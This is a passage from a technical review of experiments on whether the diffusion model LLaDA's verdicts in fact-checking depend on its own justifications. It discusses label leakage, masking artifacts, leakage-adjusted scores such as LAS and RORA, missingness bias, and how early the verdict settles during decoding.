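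LLaDA's ordinary accuracy was 86.2%. Its own texts lowered this by 28.9 percentage points and the human-written ones raised it by 10.9, which together account for the 39.8-point gap between them. Since accuracy could rise by at most 13.8 points, the human-written texts removed about four-fifths of LLaDA's usual errors (10.9/13.8).

Adjusting for class size widens the gap from about 40 points to about 50. Balanced accuracy was 45.3% with LLaDA's texts and at least about 95% with the human ones. But the two sets of texts differ in author, length, truth, direction and possibly masking, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

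The truth of the stated facts matters because a model reasoning soundly from LLaDA's false September date for Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation would answer False. The annotators' texts gave LLaDA almost no facts beyond those in its prompt, so the improvement over 86.2% probably came from the texts drawing the conclusion or just stating it.

The most serious problem is that the human-written justifications argue for the correct verdict, while at least half of LLaDA's argue for the wrong one. In the library case, a bad argument for the right verdict would be that the claim must be wrong because no city ever closes its only library. A model that detected only which verdict a text argued for would answer False and be correct. It would score close to 100% on the human texts and about 44% on LLaDA's without distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. Testing whether a model makes that distinction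 would require texts that argue for the same verdict but differ in soundness, and Devasier had none.

Inserting these texts in the reply still had a substantial effect on LLaDA's verdicts. Its ordinary accuracy of 86.2% corresponds to 368 correct verdicts out of 427, but it gave only 245 correct verdicts after reading its own masked justifications. At least 123 verdicts (29%) must therefore have gone from right to wrong, and the number could be higher if others went from wrong to right. The published accuracies don't measure how much of this effect came from the reasoning, because a surviving cue, the blanks or a fallback to False could each have turned a correct True into a False.

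## Can the remaining words still give the verdict away?

Masking "true", "false" and similar words removes the plainest statements of a verdict, but a writer can state one in many other ways. Devasier reports that words such as "hoax", "satire" and "fake news" remained in the justifications after masking. LLaDA could predict False from any of these words without relying on an argument, so leftover cues may have produced some of the verdicts in the Reliance Test.

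### Gaps in the word list

The list includes the adverbs "incorrectly", "correctly", "accurately" and "inaccurately" but not the adjectives "incorrect", "correct", "accurate" and "inaccurate". This is odd, because people usually judge a claim with an adjective ("the claim is inaccurate"). The list also has "refute" and "refuted" but not "refutes", and "support" and "supported" but not "supports". Words like "confirmed", "debunked" and "misleading" don't appear in any form.

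How much this matters depends on how the program matches entries to the text. A search for whole words would leave all of these in place. A search that also finds entries inside longer words would catch "refutes" and "supports" but miss "incorrect", because the entry is the longer word "incorrectly". If Devasier's program split each entry into LLaDA's tokens and blanked every occurrence of each token, "incorrect" might have disappeared, but so would common words from the longer phrases, such as "no" and "to".

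The justification in the Amy Coney Barrett example says that the date of confirmation "is incorrect", but Devasier evidently printed the justifications unmasked, since the one about Jammu and Kashmir still contains "true". The example therefore doesn't show whether the words left after masking can give the verdict away.

The list also removes words that can belong to an argument. If a justification says that police found no evidence of a break-in, "no evidence" reports a finding about the world. "Support" may refer to a senator's support for a bill. A longer list would catch more verdict words but also damage more arguments.

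### Why LLaDA did worse on supported claims

Devasier argues that LLaDA is much less accurate on supported claims because masking removes most of the signal from supportive texts, and LLaDA then defaults to answering False. Refutations are blunt, so their cues tend to survive masking. In supportive texts, "confirmed" is ambiguous without the words around it, and writers often hedge their support with phrases like "evidence suggests".

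This would produce the observed pattern. For a supported claim, LLaDA was given a text it had written to fit the verdict "False", and the cues left after masking led it to answer False, which was wrong. For a refuted claim, it was given a text it had written to fit "True", but masking had removed the cues, so it defaulted to False, which was right.

However, a general default to False could produce nearly the same pattern without any cues from the remaining words. LLaDA answered False for most claims of both kinds. If the default caused this, the arguments and the remaining cues together would account only for the difference of about 9 percentage points between the two rates.

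Devasier doesn't report how many justifications contained "hoax", "satire" or "fake news". These words may have been rare in the justifications for supported claims, because LLaDA had evidence that the claim was true when it wrote them. In the Barrett case, LLaDA disputed a date and didn't call the confirmation a hoax.

The human-written justifications might help decide between the two explanations, because LLaDA got nearly all the supported claims right with them. If Devasier masked these texts too, supportive justifications can still contain enough information for LLaDA to answer True after masking, and the loss of supportive words is a less convincing explanation for the 17.2%. If Devasier left them unmasked, LLaDA may have taken the verdict directly from them.

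### A good reason also predicts the verdict

If the list of masked words were extended until no reader could guess the verdict from the rest, the masking would also destroy the reasons. In the Marlow Falls example, the fact that the library reopened on 1 June is a reason because it points to False. It is harder to decide whether to mask "satire". If a story began on a satirical website, that is a real reason to disbelieve it, but the word also works almost as a label.

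One way to check for leakage is to have a second model guess the verdict from the masked justification alone. If it succeeds, the masked text still contains information about the verdict, but that information could be a leaked label, an argument or both.

In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a system that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a passage and gives its reasons. They trained a simple classifier to recover the system's verdict from the reasons. It was right 99.97% of the time with the original reasons and 99.82% with the words "AI" and "human" removed. Even when the system's verdict was wrong, the classifier recovered it from the masked reasons in 97.8% of cases.

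Su and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasons align with the verdicts. But the result would look much the same if the system used one set of stock phrases for each label. In one example, the system calls a film review "polished yet generic" and concludes that an AI wrote it. That may be an observation about the review, or a phrase the system attaches to most passages it has labeled AI. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show which is true.

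Human explanations also predict the label well. *e-SNLI* (2018) contains human explanations for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A network that saw only the explanation chose the right label 96.83% of the time. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, got 97.67% with a newer model, and including the two sentences added only about 1 percentage point. On one version of CoS-E, a set of explanations for multiple-choice questions about common sense, accuracy was 68.63% from the explanation alone and 80.84% with the question added. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the two datasets differ because the e-SNLI annotators were told to write explanations that made sense on their own.

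Some of this predictability comes from sentence form. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, point out that explanations of the form "A is a B" tend to go with entailment and "A is not a B" with contradiction. A model could learn this pattern and ignore what A and B stand for. Masking a list of verdict words would leave the pattern intact, including in the library justification, where a shutdown for repairs "is not a closure".

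Hiding the claim from the second model partly separates labels from reasons. The word "false" gives away the verdict whatever the claim was, but the reopening date counts against the claim that the library closed for good and in favor of the claim that it was open in July 2022. A correct guess made without the claim is therefore a stronger sign of leakage than one made with it, though it still isn't proof, because justifications often repeat the claim.

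In fact-checking, a leaked cue and a leaning towards False can also reinforce each other. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) describes classifiers that predicted verdicts from snippets of evidence, with or without the claim. Some snippets were leaked evidence, which already reflected a fact-checker's findings. Most of the claims from the website Snopes were labelled "false", and the share was even higher among those with leaked evidence. The classifiers seemed to use patterns in the leaked evidence to predict that label. Devasier's two explanations may therefore both be partly right, and they become harder to tell apart as a model learns to associate more cues with False.

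### Scoring leaking and non-leaking explanations separately

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, accepted that most explanations leak and tried to measure what else they contribute. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output. Their observer, a second language model called the simulator, predicted each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both.

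The prediction from the explanation alone sorts the items. If it is correct, the item counts as leaking; otherwise it counts as non-leaking. Hase and colleagues then calculate how much the explanation helped with each item. Writing "correct" as 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the calculation is:

gain = correct(input and explanation) − correct(input alone)

LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

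LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Both groups count equally, so a large number of leaking explanations can't dominate the score.

Suppose a simulator predicts a fact-checker's verdicts on ten claims, with these results:

| Group | Claims | Correct from the claim alone | Correct from claim and justification | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

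Across all ten claims, the justifications led to three more correct predictions, an average gain of 0.30. LAS is lower, at ½ × (0.375 + 0), or about 0.19, because all the improvement came from justifications that gave the verdict away.

The example also shows a weakness of LAS, which is that two claims determine half the score. One more correct prediction on either of them would raise LAS from 0.19 to 0.44. Real data can be even more lopsided. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI, so the remaining 3% of e-SNLI items determine half the score. They stress that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad.

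Some scores were also unstable. When Hase and colleagues retrained their models from three random starting points, the LAS of one system's explanations on the e-SNLI task was −15.8, −5.6 and −4.7 percentage points. Human explanations on the same task scored 4.3 with one simulator and −1.1 with another.

To check the sorting, the researchers took the simulator's place for 600 items. They guessed the answer correctly from the explanation alone for 87 of the 214 items that the model had classed as non-leaking, so many explanations in that group did give the answer away to a person. The opposite error, classing a non-leaking explanation as leaking, is likely in a task with only two verdicts, because random guessing would put about half the items in the leaking group even if every justification were blank.

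If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the formula divides by zero. This happened when Jiang and colleagues gave every explanation in their test an extra sentence stating the answer.

### Rewriting the words that leak

RORA, a three-stage method that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, finds leaking words from the data, so nobody has to list them.

1. A small classifier learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. The researchers calculate how much each word contributed to its predictions, average this over the whole dataset, and flag the words above a threshold. They chose a deliberately weak classifier, on the grounds that it could pick up shortcuts but not learn to reason.
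2. A second model, the infiller, fills in the flagged words again, once for each possible label. Words that depend on the label change between versions. A word flagged by mistake usually comes back the same.
3. An evaluator learns to predict the correct label from the question and every version of the explanation. The correct label never changes, so the rewritten words stop being a reliable guide to it. An extra penalty in training pushes the evaluator towards a single rule that works on all the versions.

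For the library claim, the infiller might write one justification that opens with "The claim is true" and another that opens with "The claim is false". Both would keep the reopening date, and the correct answer for both would be False, so the evaluator would have to learn to ignore the opening and use the date. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the flagged words because blanks can themselves become cues.

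The final score is the improvement over a baseline model that sees only the question:

score = average of [log P(correct label | question, explanation) − log P(correct label | question)]

A score of 0 means the explanation added nothing the evaluator could use. With natural logarithms, an explanation that moved the evaluator from a coin flip to certainty would score 0.693.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several facts to answer. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers compared lists like this with three kinds of text that leak the answer.

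| Explanation | With RORA | Without RORA | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.673 | Undefined |
| Vacuous: the question and answer restated as one sentence | 0.043 | 0.505 | 0.131 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | Undefined |

Without RORA, stating the answer removed nearly all the evaluator's uncertainty, and even the vacuous restatement scored four times as high as the facts. LAS also ranked the restatement above the facts. With RORA, adding the answer to the facts made almost no difference, and both texts without facts scored much lower. A larger evaluator ranked the texts in the same order but separated them more clearly, with scores of 0.381 and 0.348 for the two with facts and 0.026 and 0.024 for the two without.

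The method also changed the scores of explanations written by language models. GPT-4's score fell from 0.501 to 0.283, while the score for the human-written facts fell from 0.121 to 0.115. A likely reason is that GPT-4 sometimes stated the answer outright, as in a printed example that ends with "The answer: yes".

Because RORA averages over the whole dataset, it treats a word as a leak if it points to the same label in many different items. This helps separate labels from reasons, since "refuted" points to False in almost any justification, while "1 June" matters only to claims about one library. In fact-checking, RORA would probably flag "hoax" and "debunked" without anyone having to think of them. It would probably also flag "satire", and so give a justification less credit for the fact that a story came from a satirical website.

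The user also has to decide how aggressive the method should be. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold for flagging words from 0.1 to 0.01, the vacuous texts' score fell to about zero. Setting the training penalty too high pushed every score towards zero, including those of good explanations.

RORA measures how useful a text is to a newly trained evaluator, so it would not show whether LLaDA relied on its justifications. Jiang and colleagues also note that it doesn't assess whether an explanation is factually correct. A justification with a false date could score well if the date helped the evaluator predict the label. That would be a serious gap in fact-checking, where the Barrett justification failed because of a false date.

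### What newer leak detectors look for

Most recent detectors look for an answer that the text states outright. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) describes a keyword search for phrases such as "supports the given label", which show that the writer knew the answer in advance. People then rewrote or removed the passages it found, about 50 in 10,000 samples. In the Integrity Test, LLaDA also had the verdict in advance, so its texts might contain similar phrases.

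Detection is harder when the answer has no fixed wording. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) used a simple search to look for the correct number in solutions to competition mathematics problems. For general multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, it used a language model to look for the first passage that stated the complete correct answer. Because a text can reveal an answer bit by bit, another pass over the logic puzzles recorded when each part of the solution first appeared.

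*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports F1 scores for such detectors, measured against sentences labeled by hand. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that really leak with the share of leaks that the detector finds, and 1 is perfect. Fixed rules scored 0.82 on mathematics problems. A language model scored 0.75 on science questions and 0.70 on law-school admission questions. The detectors therefore make a fair number of mistakes, but ignoring leaks can change the result of a comparison. When the researchers excluded cases with a detected leak, six of the twelve models moved at least three places in the ranking on the science questions.

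This kind of detector would probably catch "the claim is incorrect", which Devasier's list may have missed. It is less likely to catch "hoax" used in passing, and it isn't designed to detect sentences with the typical form of a refutation.

Replacing the labels with neutral codes doesn't prevent leakage either. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which one language model learns to predict another model's classifications from examples and explanations. To stop the predictor from doing the classification task on its own, such tests replace a label like "surgeon" with "Class_0". Poché and colleagues added an explanation that only named the original class, and it beat every genuine explanation method they compared it with. They note that hiding the class name in the explanation wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a synonym could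 also reveal the class, and they recommend including a baseline that only leaks the label. For Devasier's test, that baseline could be a justification that says "this is a hoax" and gives no reason.

Their study also shows why a powerful model can be a poor choice for the leakage check. With the real class names visible, the predictor's guesses matched the classifier's outputs more than 70% of the time on several datasets before it had seen any examples or explanations. Similarly, a large model given a masked justification about Barrett's confirmation might have learned the date of the Senate vote in training. It could then use that date to guess the verdict, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the remaining words had leaked it.

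Another approach is to change the question so that the old answer no longer helps. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a judge sees a model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a related question. The explanation counts as helpful only if it improves that prediction. In the library case, the follow-up claim could be that the library was shut for part of 2022. Someone who took in only the word "false" might answer False again, but someone who understood the part about roof repairs would answer True.

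Sia and colleagues make a similar change by rule. They use the explanation to rewrite the original statement, work out what the label should now be, and check whether the model predicts it. The model never reads the explanation during this check, so the explanation's wording can't leak the label. Jiang and colleagues object that most free-text explanations are too complex to turn into logical statements. Many fact-checking justifications would be hard to convert, including the one about Biden's lead in four states, which depends on counting media projections and deciding how many are enough.

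## Can the blanks themselves change the verdict?

Masking a verdict word leaves a visible gap in the justification. The gap shows where the word was and sometimes how long it was, and these details can point to a verdict. Gaps can also disrupt a model trained on little text that contains them. In either case, the verdict may change for reasons unrelated to the argument.

### What a gap gives away

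When Jiang and colleagues designed RORA, they considered simply masking the words that leaked the answer. They decided against it, partly because English grammar can reveal what a blank hides. A negation usually attaches to an auxiliary verb such as "did", which changes the form of the main verb. Suppose someone blanks "didn't" in a sentence about the Marlow Falls library:

> The library █████ close in 2022.

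Without an auxiliary, the verb would be "closed" or "closes", so the blank must hide an auxiliary, and "didn't" is a likely candidate. In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models could exploit such clues.

Devasier's list doesn't contain "not" or "didn't", but some of its entries have the same problem:

> There is █████ that the city closed the library for good.
>
> It is █████ whether the city closed the library for good.

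"No evidence" is the only entry on the list that fits naturally in the first gap. Only "impossible to verify" and "impossible to determine" fit in the second. A gap after "The claim is" reveals much less about the masked word, since "true", "false", "supported" and "refuted" all fit there.

The length of a gap is another clue. LLaDA uses one mask symbol for each missing token, so "true" probably leaves one symbol, "no evidence" at least two and "impossible to determine" at least three. "Refuted" may also leave a longer gap than "true", because LLaDA's vocabulary splits the capitalized form into several tokens. Three symbols in a row are therefore evidence against "true".

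The list is also lopsided. Without the duplicate, 8 of its 20 entries favor True and 12 count against it, including all three multi-word phrases. A justification for False may therefore end up with more and longer gaps. Devasier doesn't report how many words the list removed from either kind of text, so the size of the difference is unknown.

In the Reliance Test, such a difference would have lowered LLaDA's accuracy, because gaps typical of a refutation would have been more common in the texts for supported claims and would have led LLaDA back to the wrong verdict, False. This could explain part of the 9-point difference in how often LLaDA answered False for the two kinds of claim.

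### Reconstructing the hidden word

LLaDA predicts every blank at once, so it can't fill in the verdict without also calculating which words probably belong in the justification's blanks, even if the experimenter never lets it write them. Masked diffusion models are trained to fill in blanks, which makes blanks familiar input but also makes the model unusually good at recovering the hidden words.

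Whether reconstruction is a fault in the test depends on how the model recovers the masked word. Suppose the justification begins "The claim is █████" and continues with the roof repairs and the reopening in June. If the model infers "false" from those facts, its verdict depends on the reasons, which is what the test should detect. If the justification instead begins "There is █████ that" and the model infers "no evidence" from the grammar, the wording around the blank has revealed the verdict. The model could also work out the missing word from the city's record in the prompt, in which case the justification has contributed nothing. The recovered word and the verdict could agree in all three cases.

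An experimenter could partly separate them by reading the probabilities that LLaDA assigns to words in the gap. If "false" is already likely when the model is given only the sentence around the gap, the leak is in that sentence. If it becomes likely only after the experimenter restores the facts about the library, the facts are responsible. This would show what the model can recover, but not whether the verdict relied on it. Devasier reports no such probabilities.

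### Lost information or damaged input?

Left-to-right models have the opposite problem. They usually learn from complete text, so an experimenter has to insert an unfamiliar placeholder or leave a broken sentence. If the verdict then changes, the cause may be the loss of the hidden word, or it may be the placeholder or broken sentence itself.

Researchers studying image classifiers faced this problem earlier. To find out which pixels a classifier relied on, they blacked out the ones that seemed important and measured the fall in accuracy. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that the fall could come from lost information or from artifacts the classifier had never seen in training. It proposes ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which trains a new model on the edited images before measuring accuracy.

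Retraining makes the blanks familiar, but it also lets the model learn to predict the answer from them. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the experimenter blanks the object, the retrained model can still answer correctly from the position of the blank. In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a classifier given only the shapes of the removed areas, and no pixels, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one given the full images.

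Their analysis carries over to text. Let T be the masked justification, B the pattern of blanks in it and V the verdict its writer argued for. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(T; V) = I(T; V | B) + I(B; V) − I(B; V | T)

The first term on the right is what the remaining words reveal once the pattern is known. The second is what the pattern reveals by itself. The third is what the pattern adds for someone who has already read the masked text. If the blanks are visible, the text already contains the pattern, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second. A special mask symbol always has this effect because it marks every gap.

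Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by filling each gap with a slightly noisy average of the neighboring pixels, which made the edits hard to spot. To test the fix, they ranked eight methods for finding important pixels twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 to 0.61. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that a fall in accuracy can still reflect the geometry of the mask, and adds that the biases may look different in text.

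LLaDA was probably less exposed to this leak than the retrained image models. Devasier didn't train it on the masked justifications, so it couldn't learn that long gaps went with False in that set. It could use only its general knowledge of English, which is enough for "There is █████ that" but perhaps not for subtler patterns.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem for text classifiers with a hypothetical model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol. The model still gives an answer, but because that symbol never appeared in the training data, the answer depends largely on design choices and random starting values.

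They also dispute part of the argument for ROAR. They argue that, for a given trained model, we know what changed the prediction, because the experimenter replaced the words and the prediction changed. The problem is that people take the result as a sign of what the model learned to rely on. By the same reasoning, a blank in the masking test can cause LLaDA to answer False, but the experimenter may still be wrong to conclude that the missing word made the difference.

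Their remedy is to add randomly masked copies of the inputs, which keep between 5% and 50% of the words, to the original model's training data. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. LLaDA's ordinary training also uses randomly masked text, so gaps should disrupt it less than they would disrupt a left-to-right model.

Training a model on some texts with the label visible and others with it masked doesn't teach it to ignore leaked labels. Jiang and colleagues show this with a constructed example. The best strategy there is to copy the label when it is visible and use the facts when it is masked, so the model uses the blank as a signal for which rule to apply.

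### How strongly language models react to placeholders

A small test on GPT-2, an old left-to-right model, suggests how disruptive placeholders can be. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of words that the model's attention scores ranked as most important, and either deleted the other words or replaced them with placeholders. They then calculated how often the kept words preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size, so that 50% is chance. The rate was 59.8% with deletion but only 12.9% and 13.4% with two kinds of placeholder, so the same words looked somewhat important under one edit and much worse than random under the others. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low rates to degenerate output and stopped using placeholders with left-to-right models. They used only 100 examples, and newer models may be less affected.

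Blanks can also push a model towards one particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call this missingness bias. In their main example, an image classifier correctly finds a brain tumor, but answers "healthy" once they mask irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumor is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without blanks:

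bias = sum over all answers of q × log(q ÷ p)

Here p is the share of original inputs that get a given answer, and q is the share of masked inputs that get it. If a fact-checker answered False for 60% of complete justifications and 76% of masked ones, the bias would be 0.76 × log(0.76/0.60) + 0.24 × log(0.24/0.40), or about 0.057 with natural logarithms. The bias is 0 when the shares don't change, even if many individual answers flipped and the flips cancelled out.

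The models Sridhar and colleagues tested included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a left-to-right model, which answered medical exam questions with words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". After they fine-tuned it on questions with half the words replaced at random, the bias from the replacements was still 0.17 on one question set and 0.15 on the other. Deleting the words instead gave inconsistent results across their tests. Their own method learns a simple linear correction to the model's output scores without changing the model, and it often worked better than retraining.

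The effect of blanks also depends on the model's design. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a conventional image network quickly changed its predictions as random patches disappeared, while a vision transformer kept its predictions even with large parts of the image missing.

LLaDA's tendency to answer False could be a missingness bias, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. LLaDA answered False for 76% of claims after reading its masked justifications. From its ordinary accuracy of 86.2%, we can calculate only that it ordinarily answers False for between 58% and 85% of claims, depending on which ones it got wrong. A proper test would compare its verdicts on the masked justifications with its verdicts on the same justifications without the blanks, but Devasier doesn't report the latter.

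LLaDA's high accuracy with the human-written justifications would show that blanks don't generally force it to answer False, but only if Devasier masked those texts too.

### Four ways to edit the same sentence

Blanking is one of several ways to remove a verdict word. The differences between them are easiest to see in an example: "The claim is false because the library reopened on 1 June."

| Edit | Result | What it removes | What it introduces |
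|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking | The claim is █████ because the library reopened on 1 June. | The word "false" | A visible gap whose position and length may hint at the word |
| Deletion | The claim is because the library reopened on 1 June. | The word and its place in the sentence | Broken grammar, which still shows where something is missing |
| Neutral substitute | The claim is checkable because the library reopened on 1 June. | The word and any visible gap | A new statement, which the reason may not support |
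| Opposite verdict word | The claim is true because the library reopened on 1 June. | The original label | A label for the other verdict, which contradicts the reason |

Replacing a verdict word with its opposite makes the text contradict itself. Garcia created a similar contradiction by putting a wrong final answer after correct arithmetic. If the model switches to True, it followed the label rather than the reason. This shows how strongly the label affects the answer when it conflicts with the reason, but not how the model would answer without a label.

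Replacing a verdict word with a neutral one comes closest to removing the label without damaging the sentence, but neutral words are hard to find. "Checkable" fits both verdicts, but "disputed" favors False and "established" favors True. Whole phrases are harder to replace, because removing one such as "There is no evidence that" means rewriting the sentence, which may add or remove part of the argument.

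Comparing the edits can show why a verdict changed. If it changes after blanking but not after a neutral substitution, the gap probably caused the change. If it changes after both, the missing label is a better explanation. If it changes only after the opposite word is inserted, the verdict didn't depend on the original label, but a new label can still wrongly change it.

The choice of edit can change a study's conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with infill, which replaces words with random ones from other examples. In a film review that reads "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", they kept only "gorgeous" and "seductive". These two words beat 92% of random sets under deletion and 68% under infill. In 5 of 28 comparisons across seven models and four tasks, switching the edit changed the conclusion about whether there was positive evidence.

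Their largest gap was on e-SNLI, where Llama 3.2's most-attended words beat random sets 86.4% of the time under deletion but only 42.6% under infill. For Qwen 2.5, the two edits agreed almost exactly, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Deletion usually gave the higher score on short texts, but infill did for most models on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two edits and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the result.

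Infill can also reveal the verdict, since a replacement word can itself suggest a label. Basu and Chakraborty blocked words associated with the answers, but such words still appeared in 3.7% of the 490 examples audited. In fact-checking, random words from other justifications could easily include "hoax" or "debunked".

### Controls for the effect of the blanks

The most direct control is to mask an equal number of other words. If masking the verdict words changes 100 verdicts out of 427, and masking the same number of random words changes 90, most of the effect probably comes from the damage. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the random choice 50 times and calculate:

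p = (1 + number of random sets with at least as large an effect) ÷ (number of random sets + 1)

If none of the 50 random sets had as large an effect as the verdict words, p would be 1/51, or about 0.02. The random words should match the verdict words in number of tokens and, as far as possible, in position and grammatical role. They will sometimes include part of the argument, such as "reopened", so it helps to report those cases separately. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a similar step for images, splitting the results by how relevant the removed object was to the question.

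Random masking is a weak test here because it leaves the verdict words visible, and they may keep the verdict the same despite the blanks. A second version would hide the verdict words in every text and add more blanks in unimportant places. If LLaDA answered False more often as blanks were added, the blanks themselves would be causing at least part of its tendency to answer False by default.

Making all the gaps the same length hides the length of the masked words, but it can also favor the wrong filler. The infiller in RORA avoids this problem because one symbol stands for missing text of any length, whereas in LLaDA one symbol stands for one token. If the experimenter shortens "no evidence" to a single blank, the sentence becomes "There is █ that the city closed the library", and the most natural filler is "evidence", which reverses the meaning. If every gap has three symbols instead,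 "true" becomes an unlikely filler everywhere. Rewriting such sentences before masking is safer, as is adding positive counterparts to the list, such as "strong evidence" for "no evidence".

A researcher can measure how much the pattern of gaps reveals by repeating the mask-only test of Rong and colleagues on text. The researcher replaces every visible word with the same neutral symbol, so only the number, length and position of the gaps remain, then trains a simple classifier to predict which verdict each text was written to support. Suppose there are 100 texts written for True and 100 for False, and 40 of the False texts contain a long gap while none of the other texts do. A classifier that answers False whenever there is a long gap and True otherwise would be right for 140 of the 200 texts, or 70%.

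Such a score would show that the pattern contains information, but LLaDA might not use it. To test whether it does, the experimenter can keep every word the same and lengthen one gap from one symbol to two. Any change in the verdict could then come only from the length of the gap.

An edit that should change nothing can also test whether editing alone shifts the answers. In the study of visual models, the researchers did this by telling the image editor to preserve the picture instead of removing an object. The equivalent for a justification would be to replace "false" with "untrue" using the same procedure that inserts the neutral words.

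Devasier reports none of these controls, but one check would need no new experiment. Some of LLaDA's justifications may have contained no words from the list, and so no blanks. The one about Amy Coney Barrett may be an example. If LLaDA answered False just as often for texts without blanks as for texts with them, the blanks probably didn't cause its preference for that answer.

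## Can a verdict that is settled early still depend on the justification?

Devasier found that LLaDA ordinarily settles its verdict before most of the justification exists. Yet in the Reliance Test, a bad justification turned many correct verdicts into wrong ones, so the justification can strongly influence the verdict even though it normally comes too late to do so.

### What happened and what would have happened

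Both findings can be true because one describes an ordinary run and the other describes an intervention. Suppose LLaDA is checking the Marlow Falls library claim and fills in False at the fourth step. Let J4 be the part of the justification written by then, perhaps only a quotation mark. The verdict comes from P(V | C, E, J4), and since J4 contains no argument, the claim and the evidence must have determined the verdict. LLaDA doesn't change a position after filling it, so nothing it writes later can change the verdict.

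The Reliance Test uses the same network and changes only its input. The network computes P(V | C, E, J), where J is a complete justification with its verdict words masked. A model can be very sensitive to an input that it seldom receives before its verdict is settled, just as a referee who makes a call before the replay is ready might have made a different one after watching it.

The justification printed with an ordinary LLaDA verdict may therefore have had almost no effect on that verdict, even though supplying a different text earlier would have changed it. The 57.3% accuracy in the Reliance Test measures how LLaDA responds in a situation that Devasier created, not how it usually reaches a verdict.

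In a diffusion model, "settled" can mean that the preferred answer, the word the model currently predicts for the blank, has stopped changing, or that the program has written it in. The preferred answer may stay the same for many steps before it is written in, and until then new text can still change it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, timed both events in LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about images. On a visual search test with 64 steps, the preferred answer reached its final value at step 6.4 on average, and the program wrote it in at step 23.7. At the earlier point, 89.4% of the positions before the answer were still blank. On two other sets of questions, the shares were 96.2% and 98.1%.

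Kim and Choi could identify the earlier point only in hindsight, because an answer counts as stable if it never changes again. Stability in one run also doesn't show what would have happened if the text had been different. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separately measures when LLaDA's predictions become stable and how much its output changes if an experimenter masks some of the text again partway through. The output changed most when this re-masking happened some time after the start of the run.

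### Holding the verdict back

LLaDA did only 2.8 percentage points better when the justification came first, and Devasier attributes the small difference to the verdict settling early in both output orders. But Llama 3.1, which has to write the two parts in the requested order, improved by the same amount, so a small effect of order is not evidence that the verdict settled early. Devasier's step-by-step record of the verdict token is better evidence, though the paper doesn't report the average step at which the verdict settled or the share of claims for which it settled early.

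Devasier then stopped LLaDA from filling in the verdict until a set share of the 64 tokens was in place.

| Share of the text in place first | Tokens (arithmetic) | Accuracy | Correct verdicts out of 427 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 86.2% | 368 |
| 25% | 16 | 86.6% | 370 |
| 50% | 32 | 79.2% | 338 |
| 75% | 48 | 73.8% | 315 |
| 90% | 58 | 71.9% | 307 |

The shortest delay did not reduce accuracy, probably because little of the justification existed by then. The first 10 to 16 tokens LLaDA generates are usually JSON punctuation and field names. With longer delays, accuracy fell steadily. Devasier tracked which verdict the model preferred while the verdict's position was still blank, and found that the preference was often right at first and then reversed as the justification grew.

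Devasier calls this refinement drift. On this account, LLaDA makes mistakes in the justification, conditions on them, and eventually replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one. In the library case, the preferred verdict might start as False and switch to True once the text includes the claim that the library "shut its doors in March". This would connect the two puzzling findings, since the sensitivity that Devasier measured in the Reliance Test would also affect generation whenever something delays the verdict long enough.

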